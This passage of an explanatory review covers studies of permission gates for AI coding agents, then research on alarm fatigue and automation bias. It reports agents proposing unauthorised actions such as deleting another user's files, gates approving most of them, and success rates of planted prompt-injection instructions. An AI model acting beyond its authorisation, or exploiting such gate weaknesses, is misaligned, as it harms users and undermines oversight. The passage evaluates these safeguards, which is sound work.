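| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

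The last column shows that the gates barely distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. A gate that blocked 30% of actions at random would approve 70% of the unauthorised ones and block 30% of the authorised ones, for a sum of 100%. Any other random rate would give the same sum. All four results are close to 100%, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often each product blocked authorised and unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's own test, the sum is about 17%.

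### Why the published error rates differ

The biggest difference is in the tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden targets beside permitted ones with similar names, while most of Anthropic's 10,000 real actions were routine. Ji and colleagues warn that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's own figures also vary with the task. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks in March. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in an experiment where human testers missed far more.

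The labels also come from different sources. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample favours actions that a person could recognise as wrong. It might not include a case where an agent quietly deleted a colleague's similarly named file. The outside tests count every action that departs from the permitted list, including a few in Yang and colleagues' data that changed nothing.

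The choice of denominator can change the error rate. In AmPermBench, the miss rate is 81% of all unauthorised changes but 70% of those the classifier checked. In Yang and colleagues' results, Claude Code approved 54% of unauthorised actions, but only 13 of its 128 tasks (10%) ended with an unauthorised change. Codex approved 93% of unauthorised actions, and 42% of its tasks ended with an unauthorised change. Codex's agent also proposed 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 24 for Claude Code's, so both the agent and the gate contributed to the difference in task rates.

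Yang and colleagues made Codex ask for approval before running commands that changed something inside its sandbox, whereas Auto-review normally checks only requests to go outside it. Their result shows how Auto-review handles such commands, but not how often Codex would use it by default.

In comparisons between products, a low rate of successful attacks can also reflect a good agent rather than a good gate. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both products against web pages and files with planted instructions. With auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But without any gate, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review prevented more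 than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### Can a gate miss a rule that nobody stated?

Of the 143 unauthorised actions in Yang and colleagues' test, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any command output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the gate approved the action.

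No checker could work out that rule from the information it had. If the same vague request leads to one permitted deletion and one forbidden one, and the checker has no information that distinguishes them, it can only guess. A stricter checker would miss fewer forbidden actions but would block more permitted ones at the same rate. These misses are therefore not fair evidence that the checker misunderstood its instructions.

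The gate is still partly at fault, though. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a request to clean up old files does not authorise the agent to decide whose files to delete. The gate could block the deletion and give the missing detail as the reason, which would prompt the agent to ask the user. A benchmark that counts only approvals and blocks would record this as a false block if the deletion turned out to be permitted. Yet asking might be the best response, as long as the questions weren't so frequent that the user stopped reading them.

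The harm is also the same whether or not anyone stated the rule. The 54% to 93% miss rates are a reasonable warning about what can happen when people give these agents vague instructions on shared systems, but they are a poor measure of how well the checkers apply rules they know. Benchmarks can at least make their hidden rules realistic. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) bases the limits in its 69 groups of tasks on security reports, tool documentation and public incidents, including the accidental deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

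### What happens when someone states the rule

Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request that specified the environment, owner and part of the system in which the agent was permitted to act. For example, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only Alex's authentication project files in the development environment. They then submitted the same recorded actions to each product's checker again.

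| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened just by moving a threshold. The paper's summary applies these miss rates to the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but its table counts all 143. The results for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because a checker doesn't always give the same answer when it is run again. Claude Code's default checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so differences of a few percentage points between products mean little.

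Stating the rule had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. It reached only 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished after its gate refused attempts to write to a memory file.

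The remaining misses had other causes. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the change was small or reversible. The cost rule for thresholds could justify some of those approvals, but a user who had forbidden the action would probably still object.

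A checker may also know a rule but be unable to tell whether it applies to the target. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. In tests that gave several models the same information, the models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they were told the rule but not shown command outputs. Showing them the outputs as well reduced this to 4%. Without a stated rule, the outputs did not reduce misses overall. Auto mode hides command outputs, which protects it from planted instructions but makes some clear rules hard to apply.

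In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found a similar benefit from clearer rules. He tested 23 models on synthetic agent actions, first with one-sentence rules such as "permanently deletes data" and then with added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. The examples raised recall for all 23 models and reduced false alarms for 21. One model's recall rose from 89% to 98%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 31% to 5%. The share had reached 31% with the short rules, despite a false-alarm rate of only 2.5% per rule, because the gate applied 23 rules to every action. Beno works for a company that is developing this kind of gate, and a language model wrote the test cases.

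These experiments probably show close to the most that clearer rules can achieve, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each one was complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken rules, or measure how much work it takes to write good ones.

Claude Code already has several places to put such rules. By default, auto mode trusts only the current project and its linked repositories, so Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* tells users to describe trusted repositories, storage and internal services in ordinary prose. Until they do, the gate can wrongly block routine uploads to a company's other systems. Both the agent and the classifier read a project's instruction file, so a rule there can change what the agent proposes as well as what the gate permits. A limit mentioned only in conversation is less reliable, since the software may drop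 it when shortening a long session. For firm limits, Anthropic recommends fixed rules that block an action or prompt the user before the classifier sees it.

### Checkers that refuse to answer

Yang and colleagues replaced each product's checker with a more capable model from the same company and left the original requests unchanged. Misses fell only for Claude Code, from 10 of 24 to one. They rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 of 35.

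The improvement in Claude Code came from refusals rather than better judgement. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no decision. This "fail closed" policy therefore blocked almost everything the first stage had flagged. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, or from 10% to 60%.

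A different fault also made a gate look cautious in Jing and colleagues' tests. They asked a small model to return its decisions in a structured format, and in one run no forbidden operations got through. The model correctly refused 22 of the 80, and the software blocked the other 58 by default because it couldn't read the model's answers. Only ten of 80 permitted operations went ahead. When they forced the answers into a valid format, the model still stopped every forbidden operation and allowed 71 permitted ones. A team that counts failed checks as correct blocks could miss this kind of fault.

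### Effects that the command doesn't show

Even with clear rules and a capable checker, a permission gate can fail if a command doesn't show what it will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because the instructions it follows are in a separate file. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this problem with a version of auto mode that used an OpenAI model as its classifier. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no gate. The two runs used different software around the agent, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

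Wu and colleagues then built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a harmful tool, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Auto mode falsely blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions but let 63% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. Their gate, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the checker a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. If the checker rejects the command, the system returns to its earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%.

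Another comparison, outside Claude Code, gave Caper's checker either no report, a model's prediction of a command's effects, or the effects observed in a trial run. With no report, the checker let 18% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 62% of their harmless twins. With predictions, harm fell to 4%, but false blocks stayed at 62% because the checker remained unsure. With observed effects, harm was 8%, but false blocks fell to 1%. The trial run adds about half a second to each approved command. Caper works only if the trial stays isolated, since restoring the files can't undo anything that has already left the system.

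## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

In many experiments, people respond more slowly to alarms after a run of false ones, and some stop responding. The effect is much weaker when people can check whether an alarm is true, and researchers did not find it among air traffic controllers. In security operations, people leave many alerts unanswered, but most of those alerts did not require a response.

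Psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect at least since Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Joachim Meyer later separated two kinds of trust in an alarm, compliance and reliance (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). Compliance should depend on precision, so false alarms should reduce it without affecting reliance. Reliance should depend on how often silence means that nothing is wrong, so misses should reduce it without affecting compliance. In the online shop's monitoring, for example, only 29% of flags are correct, but 99.8% of the intervals without a flag are free of faults, so the theory predicts low compliance and high reliance.

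### Matching responses to precision

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tested 138 students who worked on computer tasks while alarms went off. 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. A person who ignores them all makes the right decision 70 times. A person who answers 30 at random will, on average, answer nine true alarms and ignore 49 false ones, making the right decision 58 times. If a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as answering a false alarm, the best strategy is to answer every alarm. Answering some at random is never better than both answering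 all and ignoring all.

Precision can also affect how quickly people respond to warnings. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slow when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment used a simulated chemical plant whose alarm system had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the same as in Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 experiment. The 56 students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while the system checked the quality of containers of product. When a red light came on, a student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the light was right. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each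 wrong decision, and then saw how many hits, misses and false alarms the system had produced.

In the last 100 trials, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. These averages resemble probability matching, but individual students behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer more alarms than were true, such as 66% when half were true.

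Ignoring the alarms was sensible in this experiment. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so answering an alarm was the better choice only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. Students in the low-precision groups also completed more supply orders, probably because they gave alarms less attention. The same behaviour could be disastrous in a real plant, where missing a fault may be far worse than reworking a good container.

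### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. The third experiment required a check of two readings, which took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order.

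| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alarm? | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignore it |

Being able to check alarms nearly removed the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. No student ignored 90% of the alarms, even in the group where 90% were false. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group where 30% were false. The group with more precise alarms did worse because its students more often acted on them without checking. Checking also reduced the number of orders students completed, by about 19% in the three groups with the least precise alarms compared with the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

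Making the check longer had little effect, and only three of the 60 students in the third experiment ignored more than 80% of their alarms. An extra task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students ignored most alarms when 10% were true and obeyed most without checking when 70% were true. But they still usually checked when 30% were true, so the extra task only partly restored the cry-wolf effect.

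The students also seemed to mind misses more than false alarms, although both carried a two-point penalty. In the second experiment, students whose alarms were 90% true often obeyed them without checking, accepting a 10% risk of reworking a good container. Those whose alarms were 10% true would have run the same risk of error by ignoring one, but they nearly always checked. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for obeying a false alarm than for ignoring a true one.

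These results probably overstate how well checking works in live operations. In the simulated plant, a check always gave the right answer, and responding to an alarm took only a few clicks. An engineer who investigates the shop's payment service may spend half an hour and still not know whether the flag was correct.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, directly compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid, and the other three had a spoken alarm. Half of the 80 test trials contained a failure.

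One alarm was perfect. Another sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so its precision was 56%. The third never raised a false alarm but sounded for only eight of the 40 failures. The two imperfect alarms were therefore each correct in 60% of trials.

| Alarm | True alarms that students agreed with | Average time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
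| Many false alarms | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

Here the cry-wolf effect was a delay of more than a second. Students who got many false alarms still agreed with nearly all the true ones, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

As Meyer's theory predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. But false alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. The alarm that often sounded falsely never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they controlled the joystick less accurately in those silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, compared with 2.6 for students whose alarm often missed failures and 3.0 for students with no alarm.

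Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent sound may have distracted students from the joystick. False alarms may be more noticeable than misses, and so damage trust in the whole system. Or students may have glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster.

Noticeability can't be the full explanation. In later work, Meyer and others asked people to search blurred images for a particular digit and told them after every trial whether they were right, which made false alarms and misses equally obvious. The system was right 90% of the time when it gave no alarm. People relied on this silence if 95% of alarms were true, but not measurably if only 75% were. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, though they had not designed their experiments to test this.

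False alarms can be worth accepting if they come with fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of possible collisions. Making the alert more sensitive reduced misses from ten to four per 80 aircraft and raised false alerts from ten to 16, so the share of alerts that were correct fell only from 78% to 72%. Pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, but they did better at the flying task and overall accuracy improved. This result is compatible with that of Dixon and colleagues, who compared much more extreme alarms. A modest increase in false alarms may help people even though a very large one harms them.

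Alarms that miss faults also take up operators' attention. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave four groups of students alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. All four monitored better than a fifth group with no alarm, but the group with the 69% alarm had to watch the gauges more closely and did relatively worse at another task.

Onnasch and colleagues also cite a 2007 review of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids less than about 70% reliable did more harm than good. This cutoff is a poor guide for detectors of rare events. For example, the shop's monitoring is right in 98% of intervals, but 71% of its flags are false.

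### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control would be a likely place to find a strong cry-wolf effect in real work, because a computer warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and many of its warnings are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied radar records around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centres.

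*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on five centres, found that controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. It found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly, and no link between false alerts and cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

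The most likely explanation is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the aircraft on radar and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Like the students who could check each container, they had another way to tell whether an alarm was true. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system and complied less with its alerts, which fits this explanation. Two other differences may have contributed. The alerts' precision, 55%, was higher than in the experimental conditions with the strongest cry-wolf effects, and a controller who ignores a true alert risks a collision rather than the loss of two points.

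The study could also have missed a small effect. About 270 of the alerts were true, or roughly 54 per centre if there were five. If controllers ignored 2% of true alerts at one centre and 6% at another, they would ignore about one alert at the first and three at the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Centres with more false alerts may also have differed in traffic or staffing.

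Other aviation figures need care because researchers define an unnecessary alert differently. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates depended partly on whether and when controllers responded, which could hide a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a controller ignored might count as a nuisance. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief, and some may have ended before anyone needed to act.

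The 2009 result also does not show that controllers would tolerate an unlimited number of false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound.

### Security alerts

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. Practitioners' own figures varied widely. One said that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The 99% in the title, a figure often repeated in writing about these centres, comes from a remark by one analyst, who added that his team still had to look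 at every alert.

The analysts interviewed use "false positive" for two things. In a true false alarm, the detector is wrong. One company sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale raises an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data from a database. In a "benign trigger", the detection is correct, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for what was detected. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct even if the company has to keep that version for an old program.

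Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that most of their unwanted alerts were benign triggers, which are correct detections that need no action. This may explain why analysts in an earlier set of interviews, by Kokulu and others, did not regard false positives as a major problem. The distinction between benign triggers and false alarms also matters for compliance, because an analyst who closes the hundredth Java alert may trust the detector completely and know that the alert needs no action. Making the detector more accurate would not reduce these alerts.

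In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Only about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. Many of the alerts not associated with successful attacks were still not false alarms, because they correctly reported hostile acts that did no damage.

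The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. Looking at each alert for ten seconds would take 67 hours on the quietest day and 372 hours on the busiest. Nine people working eight hours each have 72 hours in total, so on the busier days they could not look at every alert even that briefly. From 2020, an automatic system handled some alerts, for example by blocking the internet addresses involved.

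An unanswered alert is not necessarily a missed attack, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder broke into one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database and used it to attack other computers. This set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. An analyst who ignored 1,000 of them could still have caught the intruder. But four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from network alerts at all, however closely analysts checked them.

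Yang and colleagues studied only one research centre, whose open network probably attracts more failed attempts than a company's. But their figures come from alert logs and investigations, while many of the most repeated figures come from surveys. For example, Conklin and colleagues write that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false. Their source is a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals, so these figures are probably the respondents' estimates.

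The figures are also hard to interpret. If 83% of each team's 4,484 daily alerts were false, about 760 would be true, whereas the Illinois centre recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years. The survey's "true" alerts must therefore include more than successful attacks, such as failed attempts. Another industry survey, reported by Security Magazine, found that 62% of respondents thought alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. This is evidence about how staff feel, but it doesn't show how often they miss attacks.

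There is less evidence on how well analysts choose which alerts to dismiss. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem 83% of the time, but they could rarely give a correct justification. They may have recognised familiar patterns without being able to describe them. As with permission gates, though, overall accuracy doesn't measure how many real problems they missed.

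A single ignored alarm can't show whether false alarms make people ignore true ones. Before criminals stole card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, its new detection system raised an alarm about their software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool. But we can't tell whether earlier false alarms caused the mistake without knowing how many similar alarms the team had seen and what it had done about them.

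### Hospital alarms

Hospital monitors raise an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen goes outside its limits. Conklin and colleagues write that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, citing a 2023 paper by Burdick and others. They also cite a 2012 paper by Cvach for a rate of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care.

At that maximum, a bed would produce an alarm about every four minutes. If 85% were invalid, 52 of the day's alarms would be valid, but at 99.4% invalid, only two would be. A nurse in the first unit would meet a valid alarm about every half hour, while one in the second might finish a shift without any. The range may partly reflect different definitions of an invalid alarm, as in security. A loose sensor produces a false reading, whereas a patient turning over may cause a real but harmless rise in heart rate.

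Conklin and colleagues cite two further papers, from 2014 and 2015, as evidence that the cry-wolf effect measurably slows hospital staff's responses to true events. Slower responses on wards with many false alarms would not prove that the false alarms were the cause. Very ill patients need more monitoring and more care, so nurses may hear more alarms on shifts when they have less time to answer them. In Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment, an extra task alone made students ignore more alarms, even though the alarms' precision was unchanged.

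ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked alarm hazards first among health-technology hazards in 2011. The ranking is an expert judgement about risk and is weak evidence of how often staff miss a valid alarm.

### Fatigue or a reasonable response?

People may ignore alarms because they are tired, are too busy, or have learned that the alarms are rarely true. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment shows that the third reason can be enough. The students worked in blocks of only 13 minutes and knew the alarm's precision. Those with the least precise alarms ignored even more of them in the second block than in the first, probably because they had settled on a strategy that earned more points.

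The usual definition of alert fatigue does not separate these causes. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, say that it occurs when at least one of three quantities exceeds what a centre can tolerate. These are the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. If *Q*(*t*) is accuracy after *t* hours, the last quantity is

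Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*).

A team that sensibly skips all its Java alerts would have a high share of undecided alerts and could therefore meet this definition without being tired. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of fatigue, but only if the alerts and the workload are similar at the start and end of the shift. A detailed log could help separate the causes:

| Likely cause | Which alerts people ignore | What should restore their responses |
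|---|---|---|
| Low precision | Types that have rarely been true | Experience of more precise alerts |
| Too much work | More of all but the most urgent types when the queue is long | A shorter queue |
| Tiredness | More of every type late in the shift, even with a short queue | Rest |

The log would also need to show which of the ignored alerts were true. True alerts are too rare for a random check to find many, so a centre could plant realistic ones at random times. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% in the first hour of a shift to 80% in the last, it would need about 200 planted alerts in each of those hours, spread over many shifts. It would also have to plant few enough each day to avoid adding much to the workload or making true alerts seem more common than they are.

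Few researchers have collected data of this kind. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for screening security alerts and found that only a small subset had field evidence from working centres. Most of the others used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. These can show whether a tool removes false alarms, but not whether analysts then pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

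Ignoring alerts may be a mistake even when it is a considered choice. Suppose a one-minute check costs $1. At a precision of 0.01%, checking is worthwhile only if catching a true alert saves more than $10,000 on average. The first alert of an attack might save that much, but the thousandth saves nothing if someone has already responded. An analyst may therefore be right to skip repeated alerts, but skipping every alert of a low-precision type could mean missing the first sign of an expensive attack.

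The consequences may also differ for the person making the choice and for the organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues heard that analysts at outside security firms often pass doubtful alarms to the customer because they fear the consequences of staying silent. This protects the analyst, but the customer receives more alarms that need no action. Within a single company, analysts can instead have an incentive to dismiss doubtful alarms if managers judge them by how many alerts they close each day.

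## Why do people accept automated flags that are wrong?

In experiments, people follow from under a tenth to nearly three-quarters of the wrong advice they get from automated systems. They tend to follow less of it when they know the task well, can see that the advice is wrong, or have already reached their own answer. In several of these experiments, people also reject correct advice.

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because no flag appeared (an omission error). Most experiments test commission errors, which are easier to stage.

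### Effort, belief and attention

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on why people rely too much on automation. One explanation is that accepting advice saves effort. Another is that people believe the machine can analyse the evidence better than they can. The third is that attention is limited, so a person with several tasks gives less attention to the task that a machine also covers.

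Each of these explanations leads to a different prediction. If people are saving effort, they should accept more wrong advice when checking takes longer. If they believe the machine is superior, they should follow its advice more readily than the same advice from a person. If they are paying too little attention, they should make these errors more often when they also have a second task.

The early evidence came from flight simulations that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues ran in the 1990s. In one of them, students worked with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it more often than students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka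 and colleagues' explanation that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have.

There is less evidence that people accept wrong flags because they believe the machine is superior. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. People may therefore be deferring to advice in general, and automation bias may partly be the same deference when the adviser is a machine.

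### How to measure the bias

A person who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so their agreement doesn't prove that the advice caused the error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If they would have misread 15% of those heart traces without a computer, the computer's readings caused errors in only 10%.

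A fair test compares decisions on the same cases with and without the aid:

commission effect = P(error | wrong advice) − P(error | no advice)

omission effect = P(miss | silent aid) − P(miss | no aid)

The cases have to be the same because an aid is often wrong on cases that people find hard too.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews measured the omission effect in ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI did not mark, their median recall was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, an omission effect of 32 percentage points. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which fits the attention explanation. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included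 many AI errors, so the effect could be quite different in size in ordinary screening.

Researchers can measure commission errors by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but they replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The paper cites a review of earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals may have been chance, since experts do not always give the same answer when they judge the same image twice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

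When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as good as the expert and their errors are independent, so it is not necessarily a sign of bias. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way, which suggests that they often give good advice too little weight.

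People who show automation bias can still do better with the aid than without it. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases when working alone, 85% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers the doctor's accuracy by twice as much as correct advice raises it, but the aid still improves overall accuracy if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

### Experiments with high rates of error

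In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of findings, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
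|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences include the help given by correct advice as well as the harm done by wrong advice, though they are often read as harm alone. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, not 60. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the category, which is some further evidence that the AI influenced them. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, a rate Sánchez considers far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

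A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5% of those without.

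If these averages cover all six cases, and the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the errors may have been larger, since only about 70% in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Like the mammography experiment, though, the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that the training was not enough to prevent the loss, but it can't show whether the training helped.

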